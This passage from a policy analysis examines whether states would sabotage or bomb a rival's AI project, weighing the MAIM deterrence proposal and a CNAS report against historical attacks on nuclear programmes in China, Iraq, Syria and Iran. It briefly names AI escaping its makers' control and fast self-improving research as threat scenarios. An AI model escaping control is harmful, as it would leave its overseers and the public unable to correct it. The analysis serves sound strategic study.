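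The United States is currently ahead. On Burdette and Demelash's account, it will be more likely to attack China after building AGI than China is to attack it beforehand. Yet most American writing on the subject is about what the United States should do if it falls behind.

### Which event would justify a strike

Several critics of MAIM object that it has no clear threshold. Deterrence is easier when both sides know which act will bring a response, such as soldiers crossing a border. AI systems improve gradually, which makes a threshold harder to define.

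Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a threshold, the intelligence recursion, which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development". They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI by themselves. They agree that "AGI" would be useless as a threshold because the term is too vague to shape a rival's expectations.

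Their definition excludes today's AI-assisted research, but in practice it may be hard to tell when assisted research becomes autonomous. Suppose AI does 60% of the research at Red's company in January, 80% in April and 95% in July, while people still approve the largest experiments. No single day marks the start of autonomous research, and Red could keep a few people in the approval process for years and truthfully deny that its research was autonomous.

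A second defence is that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that courts routinely apply vague terms like "reasonable", and people still adjust their behaviour. Governments can clarify an initially vague threat by talking and, in the worst case, can use early sabotage to show the rival that it has gone too far.

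One weakness of the comparison with the power grid is that everyone would notice a national blackout within minutes, whereas a recursion could run for weeks inside a building that looked no different from the outside. A deliberately ambiguous policy may deter Red, but if Red's company has automated nine tenths of its research, the policy doesn't help Blue's ministers decide whether to act that week or wait.

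A threshold must also leave enough time to act. Abecassis warns that a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If Blue needs two months to notice a recursion and another to decide and act, a recursion that takes a year leaves it nine months to spare, but one that takes three weeks will be over before Blue knows it has begun. Survey evidence leans towards the slower pace but doesn't settle the question. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. This forecast covers technology in general, and AI research could speed up sooner.

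If the recursion turns out to be too late a threshold, Hendrycks and Khoja would move to an earlier one, with a wider margin of safety, and use inspections to enforce it. This solves the problem of speed, but the earlier the threshold, the more ordinary projects cross it. For example, a limit on the size of training runs would cover companies that only wanted to improve a translation service, whereas a ban on fully autonomous research would affect a handful of companies at most.

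Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney suggest in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that neither the United States nor China may be able to gain a decisive advantage, because they are only months apart. In that case, no threshold would justify the danger of a strike. The reply is that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that the rival could never close, but governments may not share that forecast. Wildeford and Delaney, along with Abecassis, also suspect that governments lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on AI companies, and that military cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. This is persuasive about preparations, which agencies can make on their own initiative. But in most countries only the political leaders can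 order an attack that risks a war, and the critics doubt those leaders' foresight.

### Poor visibility can delay a strike or bring it forward

Jason Ross Arnold, another critic of MAIM, argues that outsiders can see little of a rival's progress and that a sudden jump in ability could surprise them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry that a state would misjudge its rival's progress and attack too early. In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both dangers are real, but argue that they come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

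That is partly right, because states would spy on each other and misread what they found under any policy. But a government that has announced a policy of sabotage can act on a mistake more easily, because its agencies have plans ready and its officials have already defended such attacks in public. Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is gradual escalation, which would limit the harm done by an early error, since spoiling a harmless training run is much less serious than bombing a harmless data centre. However, the rival may discover from the lighter measures how the saboteur got in.

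RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence") finds that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act early especially strong. The same uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they can't tell how large or how near the danger is.

Which of these happens depends partly on what a government believed to begin with. In this example, Blue's cabinet has one opportunity to strike before its means run out. As before, striking is better than doing nothing if the probability that Red's project is real exceeds 25%. A relaxed cabinet puts that probability at 10%, and a suspicious one puts it at 30%. If neither can learn anything more, the relaxed cabinet does nothing and the suspicious one strikes, even though by its own estimate there is a 70% chance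 that the project is not a threat.

Now suppose both cabinets have an intelligence service that flags 90% of real projects and 10% of harmless ones.

| | Relaxed cabinet (10%) | Suspicious cabinet (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| With no further evidence | never strikes | always strikes |
| How often the service raises the alarm | 18% of the time | 34% of the time |
| Belief after an alarm | 50%, so it strikes | 79%, so it strikes |
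| Belief without an alarm | 1%, so it holds back | 5%, so it holds back |

Better intelligence makes the suspicious cabinet far less likely to attack but the relaxed cabinet more likely to, and half of the relaxed cabinet's strikes would hit harmless projects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect transparency to calm a rivalry. Based on these figures, it would do so if governments were already alarmed.

Most governments are now probably closer to the relaxed cabinet. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no concrete evidence of superintelligence, and no experience with it, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They think this complacency is dangerous in other ways but concede that it may make preventive war less likely. It could disappear quickly, though. A single dramatic result from a rival's laboratory might raise a cabinet's estimate from 10% to 30%, and after that a lack of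 evidence would count in favour of striking.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that most of the danger lies in the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when each side may misjudge the other. She argues that faster development could make the rivalry more stable by shortening that period. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already driving companies to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or violent conflict.

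Powell's model also counts against Kreps's proposal, because in the model bargaining fails when power shifts too quickly for concessions to keep up. The proposal would leave less time for misjudgement but might make power shift more in each remaining month. It makes most sense if AGI changes the military balance only slowly, because the situation would then become clear while there was still time to make a deal.

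Some critics of MAIM prefer to make strikes less worthwhile. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the idea of resilience, drawing on measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If America's AI industry could absorb an attack and keep operating, an enemy would gain little by attacking it.

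This directly contradicts MAIM, under which data centres should stay vulnerable and heavy protection may look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Both sides have a point, because the effect of protection depends on when it is in place. An industry that is already resilient offers its enemies no window of opportunity, but announcing a three-year programme to become resilient shows them when the window will close.

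### The proposal to plan for strikes on China

The most explicit public discussion of an American strike comes from Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration who wrote the CNAS report on AGI. He divides the rivalry into four successive phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. A government faces different choices in each phase.

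Stokes considers preventive attack in a scenario where China makes a surprise breakthrough, perhaps building on its strength in robotics, and is about to reach AGI first. The American options would range from diplomacy through espionage and cyberattack to military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes could come before or after China reached AGI.

In the third phase, the "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack (report quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He treats bombing as far more serious, a threshold neither country has crossed with the other, and says American agencies should weigh the risk that bombing would lead to a general war.

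A strike might be worth considering even after China had AGI, because China would still have to turn it into power. Stokes lists five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. It could raise economic growth, give a state more influence over the world's information, produce new military capabilities, escape its makers' control, or upset politics at home and abroad. Growth and influence would take time to build up, so an American president who did not strike while China was on the cusp of AGI might have a second opportunity, though against a rival that was getting stronger. If the main fear were loss of control, however, a strike after China had AGI might be useless.

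The report's published recommendations do not call for bombing anything, though the headlines made the proposal sound more aggressive than it is. Besides the exercise on intervention, the report recommends that the government develop a sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI. The leaders of the two countries had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up further talks. At an online event in September, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify an attack.

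A government that decides in advance what evidence it would require for a strike is less likely to lower its standard during a crisis. It may also discover that its agencies cannot collect that evidence, and Stokes says that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to gather technological secrets. But preparation also carries a risk, because agencies that have spent a year selecting targets may come to regard a strike as a normal option.

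Chinese media reacted angrily. The news site Guancha headlined its article of 4 September 2026 "鲁莽至极" ("reckless in the extreme"), a judgement it took from the American arms analyst William Hartung. He had warned that striking Chinese data centres because of how China might one day use them could start a war between two nuclear powers. Guancha complained that Stokes had used a technology that doesn't yet exist as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that open discussion of such strikes would make the atmosphere more hostile. The next day Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, interviewed Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute under a headline that attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety.

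These articles show how the idea sounds in China, but they are poor evidence of what Beijing would do. Neither discusses whether China might want to stop an American project. Chinese officials can read the report too, and they would be prudent to assume that some American planning is under way. The obvious precautions are to disperse computing power and reveal less about it. Either would make it harder for Washington to see what China was doing. It would also shorten the time in which a strike could work, so public debate about whether to strike may help create the closing window it describes.

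### When a government would accept the risk of nuclear war

The strongest reason to doubt that either leading AI power would attack the other is that both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine such a state going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Training an AI system kills nobody and resembles ordinary business. They add that cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's AI programme, so the attacker could take a terrible risk and still fail.

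They nonetheless think a state might accept the risk to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They compare this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles. The danger would be greatest if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement that Hendrycks and colleagues call a recursion.

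The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis supports only part of the conclusion. President Kennedy accepted a risk of nuclear war, but he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted, and the blockade left room for a settlement. He also had photographs of the missiles to show allies and the public, while a president who feared a recursion might have no such visible evidence.

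Visible progress in a rival's AI project can make a government much more willing to risk nuclear war, even if its values don't change. Suppose a government considers nuclear war three times as bad as domination by a rival, and a strike has an 80% chance of preventing that domination. If the government thinks the chance of domination is 10%, it should accept at most about a 3% chance of nuclear war. If an unmistakable intelligence explosion raises its estimate to 90%, it should accept up to 24%. These numbers are invented, and a government that considered nuclear war a hundred times worse than domination would accept less than 1% in either case.

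*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, applies this reasoning to the case for an American race to superintelligence. People who favour a race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States wins. The race would then create the danger that winning was supposed to prevent. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, openly declaring such a programme would alarm a rival years before the programme produced anything.

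A supporter of racing could escape the trap by denying that Beijing sees the stakes. Some evidence supports this. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which fits what CNAS found about Beijing's priorities. But this argument weakens the case for hurrying, which rests largely on the fear that China will get there first. If Beijing is not trying to, the United States has more time than supporters of racing suppose.

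A strike might also come during a war that began over something else. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip industry, more likely to end in war. Two nuclear powers already at war would have less reason to spare each other's data centres, because much of the harm that deters an attack in peacetime would already have happened. Even a government that would never start a war over AI might use a war already under way to set back its rival's project.

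### Who would strike, and when

The analysts disagree about who would attack and what would trigger the strike, so they place the most dangerous moment at different points, some before AGI is developed and some after.

| Source | Likely attacker | Trigger | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Any capable rival of a state that is racing to superintelligence | Fully autonomous AI research, especially if the racer has ignored earlier warnings | Once the recursion begins, with lesser sabotage before that |
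| Burdette and Demelash | More likely the state that already has AGI | A rival's approach to AGI, if leaders expect large, fast and lasting gains from it | Between the first state's AGI and the second's |
| Kreps, in Perry World House | Either side, by miscalculation | A misreading of the other's progress | During the long ambiguous period before AGI |
| Stokes, for CNAS | The United States, if it were behind | A Chinese breakthrough | On the cusp of AGI or soon after it |
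| Katzke and Futerman | A rival that expects superintelligence to be militarily decisive | The other state's progress in a race to build it | Before the race is won |
| Rendall and colleagues | A state that fears its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage | An evident intelligence explosion | Late, when the danger is hard to deny |

All of these triggers concern the rival's progress. The attacker's own means get much less attention, although Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An attacker that waits for these triggers may lose some of its means first. Blue's cabinet, for example, expects Red's AI to become dangerous in October, which is roughly when Hendrycks and Khoja would consider sabotage justified and when Rendall and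 colleagues would expect the danger to become plain. But Blue will lose its least violent option in May.

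## The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced choices like Blue's since the Second World War, when they first had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. These decisions are the closest historical evidence because the rival's project was approaching a threshold that the government dreaded, and the targets often became harder to destroy as the rival dug tunnels or spread the work over more sites.

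A government that sees a window closing does not usually attack. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow reached this conclusion in *Windows of opportunity* (1984), written when many Americans feared that new Soviet missiles had opened a window of vulnerability for the United States. Germany's conduct before the First World War fits his view. In 1905 Germany could have fought France with little danger from the east, because Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany instead went to war nine years later, against a Russia that had largely recovered. Van Evera's list of wars doesn't contradict Lebow, since it leaves out the windows that closed peacefully.

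### How often states attack, and how well it works

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) compiles every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. A state counted as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised one that never took place, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private. Talk in newspapers or think tanks did not count. Fuhrmann and Kreps then tested statistically what made states more likely to attack or seriously consider it.

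Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks on nuclear programmes were more likely when the two countries had fought each other before, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or when the two governments had very different foreign policy aims. Past fighting had a coefficient of 2.845 in their model, nearly three times its standard error, and Fox and colleagues got the same figure when they reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code. The rerun confirms the arithmetic but does not show that the pattern will hold in new cases.

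Surprisingly, the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attacks in statistical tests, but individual cases suggest that it can. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how India decided against bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, partly because officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". President George W. Bush refused to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback". With so few attacks to analyse, a statistical test can easily miss a real influence. Leaders may also cite these risks when their main reason for holding back is that the threat doesn't seem serious enough.

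Peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes are rare. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The rest took place during wars or, in Iraq in the 1990s, during the long confrontation that followed one. Countries have more often considered an attack and not carried it out. Fuhrmann's survey includes seven pairs of countries in which this happened before the target had a bomb. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's Kahuta plant that India cancelled at the last minute, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant. The true number of such cases is probably higher, because governments can keep abandoned plans secret for decades.

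The two researchers also studied whether attacks work, using 16 cases from 1942 to 2007. The peacetime raids only modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective because the bombs often missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. Some Iraqi nuclear plants survived the Gulf War of 1991 because the United States didn't know about them.

The attacks that succeeded came well before the target was close to building a bomb. At that stage the attacker has the weakest case in international law and can expect the most criticism. Blue would face the same trade-off. A strike in February might do more damage than one in September, but Blue would have much less evidence to show its allies.

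### Why the United States did not attack China

In the early 1960s the United States was far stronger than China, and President John F. Kennedy badly wanted to stop China's nuclear programme. One of his advisers recalled that he saw a Chinese test as likely to be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how his government responded to the programme. A senior arms control official remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple".

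American intelligence agencies could not tell Kennedy how long he had before China would build a nuclear weapon. Burr and Richelson's (2001) document collection, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, includes some of their forecasts.

| Date of forecast | When analysts expected China's first test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably in 1963 |
| February 1961 (US Air Force) | Possibly in late 1961 |
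| April 1962 | Early 1963 at the soonest, but probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the soonest, but more likely later in 1964 or in 1965 |
| 26 August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | Within six to eight months, though possibly at any time |

China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964.

The analysts knew their information was poor. In the July 1963 estimate, published by the State Department as *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), they wrote that they were "not able to judge the present state" of the programme. Their main mistake was to assume that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as other countries' first bombs had. They mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor and thought a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, but Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory weapons material by mid-January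 1964.

This mistake would also have affected an attack. One option was to drop a team of saboteurs from Taiwan, which American planners thought might be able to destroy Baotou. Destroying only Baotou would have spared the plant that was enriching the uranium for the bomb.

Better evidence arrived before China's nuclear test. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at the test site, and an agent reported that China's premier had told Mali's leader the test would take place in October. Allen Whiting, a State Department analyst, concluded that a test was imminent. US intelligence agencies did not reach that conclusion in their official estimate, because they believed China could not yet have enough plutonium. Blue's cabinet is counting on the June report to settle whether Red's project is real, but even accurate evidence may not help if the intelligence service has already decided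 what Red's AI must look like.

Kennedy preferred to act with the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who played down the danger. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, and asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes. By December the US military had a plan for air attacks, but the plan needed so many sorties that the military chiefs suggested looking into nuclear weapons instead.

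Robert Johnson, a planner in the State Department, was the first civilian official to study the case for an attack in detail. In 1963 he had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. In April 1964 he concluded that an attack would "buy some time", perhaps four or five years. The United States might not know about all the targets, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson thought an attack would make more sense as a response to open Chinese aggression.

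President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers took a similar view on 15 September 1964. They preferred to let the test go ahead rather than attack alone without provocation, and Johnson agreed. The question was effectively settled ten days later, when the Soviet ambassador again showed no interest in joint action.

The chance to prevent China's first nuclear test was closing faster in September 1964 than under Kennedy, so the shrinking window can't explain why the US government became less willing to strike. Lyndon Johnson was running for re-election as the peace candidate and did not want a war with China. Burr and Richelson also infer that he didn't find a Chinese bomb intolerable, although they could not establish whether he had read Robert Johnson's full studies. In terms of Blue's choice, the expected loss from the rival's success had become too small to justify a strike, even at the last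 chance to make one.

Calls for an attack continued after the test. Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek, demanded one before China could build missiles or aircraft to deliver its bombs. In 1965 US Navy officials expected that within a few years China would have submarines that could launch nuclear missiles, and they proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. People who want an attack can often find another deadline when the first one passes, which can make waiting look riskier than it is.

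Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack on China's nuclear programme would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. The prediction that China would be cautious with its bomb proved more accurate than Kennedy's fears. A delay of five years would have moved China's first test to about 1969, when Richard Nixon became president and began to seek a new approach to China. This judgement is easier to make in hindsight, and Blue can infer little from China's restraint about how a state with a decisive advantage in AI would behave.

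### Osirak and the programme that followed

Israel had a much more definite deadline in 1981. Iraq had bought a research reactor called Osirak from France, and the Israeli government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* recounts the Israeli argument that the attack had to come before the reactor began running, because bombing it later could cause a meltdown. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs".

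Israel's bombs would have destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor just as well a year after the 1981 strike, but by then an attack might have spread radioactive material around Baghdad. The window was closing because a strike would soon do more harm, even though it would be no less likely to succeed. American officials had the same worry in 1963, when they sent a spy plane with an infrared camera to find out whether the suspected reactor at Baotou was hot, which would have ruled out an attack, but the plane failed to get the pictures. Attacking an AI project could similarly become more harmful if hospitals and banks came to depend on the same data centres.

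Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspected it. This did not reassure Israel, which had fought Iraq in earlier wars. A company in Red might likewise open its data centres to visitors and still fail to convince Blue that it was only building commercial products.

The raid worked in a narrow sense. It destroyed the centrepiece of Iraq's nuclear programme, and France, Iraq's main supplier, refused to help afterwards. But Braut-Hegghammer, using new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that the attack triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. This programme was grossly inefficient and had to use a slower, more difficult method, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. She concludes that a preventive attack can increase the long-term risk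 that the target will get the bomb.

Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb therefore depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. If Saddam Hussein had been about to use it for weapons, the raid forced him onto a slower route and gained Israel several years. If he had been content to keep his options open while inspectors and French engineers monitored the reactor, the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that no weapons programme existed in 1981 makes the second possibility more likely, but it can't show what Saddam would have decided in 1985. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the secret programme.

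An attack does not always provoke a larger secret effort. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria before it started operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins and never rebuilt it. Syria had relied on North Korea to build the plant, while Iraq had enough money and scientists to start again in a different way. A leading AI company is more like Iraq, because its researchers would still know how to build the system after losing a data centre. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief, also warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. A government that believed it had solved the problem might look less carefully for a replacement.

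### Stuxnet and the attempt to buy time

Covert sabotage can slow a programme without starting a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has acknowledged it. The American journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that officials in Washington hoped the operation would slow Iran's programme and also convince Israel that it didn't need to bomb.

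Estimates of the delay vary widely. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed at Natanz. American officials told Sanger that Iran had lost 18 months to two years. Sceptics point out that Iran replaced the machines within months and that its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The officials' estimate depends on how much progress they thought Iran would otherwise have made, which nobody can check, and Iran's centrifuges were unreliable even without sabotage.

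The worm worked best while Iranian engineers blamed the damage on faulty parts or their own mistakes. After security researchers found it in 2010, Iran could look for it and strengthen its defences. Blue's cyber agency would face the same problem, because using its access to Red's networks to gain a few months would probably make it lose that access sooner. Such a delay is most valuable to a government that has a plan for using it. Serious negotiations with Iran did follow, but only in 2013, after several more years of sanctions and threats.

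### Iran and the "zone of immunity"

In 2011 and 2012 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", in which enough of its nuclear work would be in protected sites to make an Israeli attack ineffective. His main concern was Fordow, an enrichment plant built inside a mountain near Qom. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in a March 2012 speech, quoted by Fuhrmann, that "none of us can afford to wait much longer".

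Barak's deadline depended on Israel's weapons, not on when Iran could build a bomb. Iran might enter the zone of immunity years before it had a nuclear weapon, or without ever deciding to make one. Blue's May deadline is of the same kind.

The United States could wait longer than Israel because it had a 30,000-pound bomb designed to reach deeply buried targets and the heavy bombers to carry it, and Israel had neither. American officials also thought that Iran would need about a year to build a weapon once it decided to, and that they would probably notice. President Barack Obama said he would not let Iran get a nuclear weapon, while Israeli leaders wanted to stop it from being able to build one. The two allies disagreed about the threshold and how much time was left before Iran reached it.

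Once its own chance to strike had passed, Israel would have to rely on America to act. Israeli leaders could not be sure that a future president would take the risk, and Obama could not bind his successors. This resembled the commitment problem between rivals, except that the promise in doubt was to attack. If Blue had a stronger ally with other ways to stop Red's project, Blue's cabinet could be calmer about letting May pass without a strike, but only if it trusted that ally.

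Israel did not attack Iran in 2012 or 2013, although Netanyahu told the United Nations in September 2012 that Iran could have most of the enriched uranium it needed for a bomb by the following spring or summer. In recordings that became public in 2015, Barak said that he and Netanyahu had wanted to attack in 2010, 2011 and 2012. He blamed doubts about the army's readiness, reluctant ministers and an inconvenient joint exercise with the Americans. Fuhrmann and Kreps also noted in January 2012 that the last two heads of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, did not regard an Iranian bomb as a threat to Israel's existence.

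Israel may also have issued its warnings to push its allies to impose harsher sanctions. A government with that aim has reason to announce a deadline even if it is not sure the deadline is real. Barak's account suggests that at least he and Netanyahu were serious, but outsiders could not have known this in 2012. Public statements about a closing window are therefore poor evidence of what a government believes or intends.

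A 2015 deal limited Iran's enrichment and gave inspectors more access. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June, using its heaviest bombs against Fordow. Netanyahu said that Iran could build a weapon within months or a year. In March, however, the head of US intelligence had told Congress that the intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building one. The attack was preventive on either view, since nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon.

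Barak seems to have been right that Israel alone would struggle to destroy Fordow, but the chance to attack remained because the United States had the means and eventually used them. Israel's own position also improved in 2024, when it badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences. A cabinet that had treated 2012 as its last chance would have been wrong by 13 years, and in that time Iran did not build a bomb. Waiting did have a downside, because Iran accumulated far more highly enriched uranium than it had in 2012.

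The 2025 attack on Iran also tested the earlier research. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought such an attack less likely than the news suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. Israel had that history by 2025, since Iran had fired missiles directly at it in April and October 2024 and Israel had struck back at targets inside Iran. One case can't prove much, but this one fits their finding about past violence better than the idea that attacks follow from technical deadlines.

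They also argued that an attack was unlikely to work because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had enough experts to rebuild. The campaign did destroy or badly damage the enrichment plants that inspectors knew best, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). How long this delayed the programme is much less certain. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, while in July 2025 the Pentagon estimated one to two years. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, thought that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

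More recent reports do not resolve the disagreement, because Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The IAEA estimates that on the day Israel attacked, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the size or location of that stock. In 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026), the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

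The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and again struck nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. If the Pentagon's estimate was right, the delay from the first attack would have ended between the summers of 2026 and 2027. The second round of strikes presumably moved that date, but the UN nuclear watchdog cannot measure by how much. The war also had other causes and aims, so it does not prove that the first attack failed.

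The loss of inspectors may matter as much as the damage from an attack. In early November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. In Bas and Coe's model, a long silence can make a watching state more suspicious even when nothing has happened, so an attack that drives out inspectors can create the uncertainty that leads to another attack.

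### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

No international agency inspects AI laboratories as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. Until June 2025, Israel and the United States largely agreed on how much uranium Iran had, even if they disagreed about its intentions. Blue has no such figure for Red's company. It must rely on its spies, on what the company publishes and on models that outsiders can test. Like Kennedy's analysts, it could be badly wrong about a project whose buildings it can photograph. Blue has no inspectors to lose by attacking, but it might lose other sources, since a company that now publishes its research could stop after an attack.

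Nuclear programmes also have thresholds that outsiders can identify. Israel could estimate when the Osirak reactor would start running, and American instruments detected the Chinese test on the day it happened. The United States had announced more than two weeks earlier that a test might be near, to reduce its effect on China's neighbours. An AI company doesn't need to do anything outsiders could detect when its system becomes able to do its researchers' work, so a government could more easily convince itself that the threshold was close.

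Making bomb material is slow, which gave governments time. An enrichment plant needs thousands of machines, and inspectors who know how many are running can calculate how long it will take to make enough uranium for a bomb. The uranium also has to be stored somewhere, even if its location is unknown. An AI company can copy its model weights far faster than a plant can enrich uranium, and better methods might let the company reach a dangerous level of ability with the chips it already has. Estimates of the delay from bombing a nuclear plant are therefore a poor guide to the delay from bombing a data centre.

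The most serious difference between these cases and AI is that the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Almost all the attacks on nuclear programmes were against countries that didn't. The main exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona and missed. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities during fighting on their border but did not attack them. The United States and China would be likely to consider attacking each other's projects under Fuhrmann and Kreps's three conditions: they fought in Korea, China is a one-party state, and their aims conflict. But the study covered only targets without nuclear weapons, so its finding that fear of retaliation doesn't deter attacks tells us little about these two countries.

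Nuclear powers have never attacked each other's nuclear programmes, but this also doesn't show that they will never attack each other's AI projects. Once a rival has the bomb, there is less to gain from attacking its nuclear plants, because the attack can no longer prevent what the attacker feared most. If a nuclear-armed rival had not yet built superintelligence, an attack on its AI project could still do so. Kennedy did not have to weigh such a gain against the risk of nuclear retaliation from China in 1963, because China did not yet have the bomb.

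## Whether a rival's AI could secure its own networks during a standoff

A government that hopes to sabotage an AI project has to consider that the company running it can repair its software in days, possibly without anyone outside noticing. Nuclear programmes never had this kind of protection. Iran, for example, needed years to build an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

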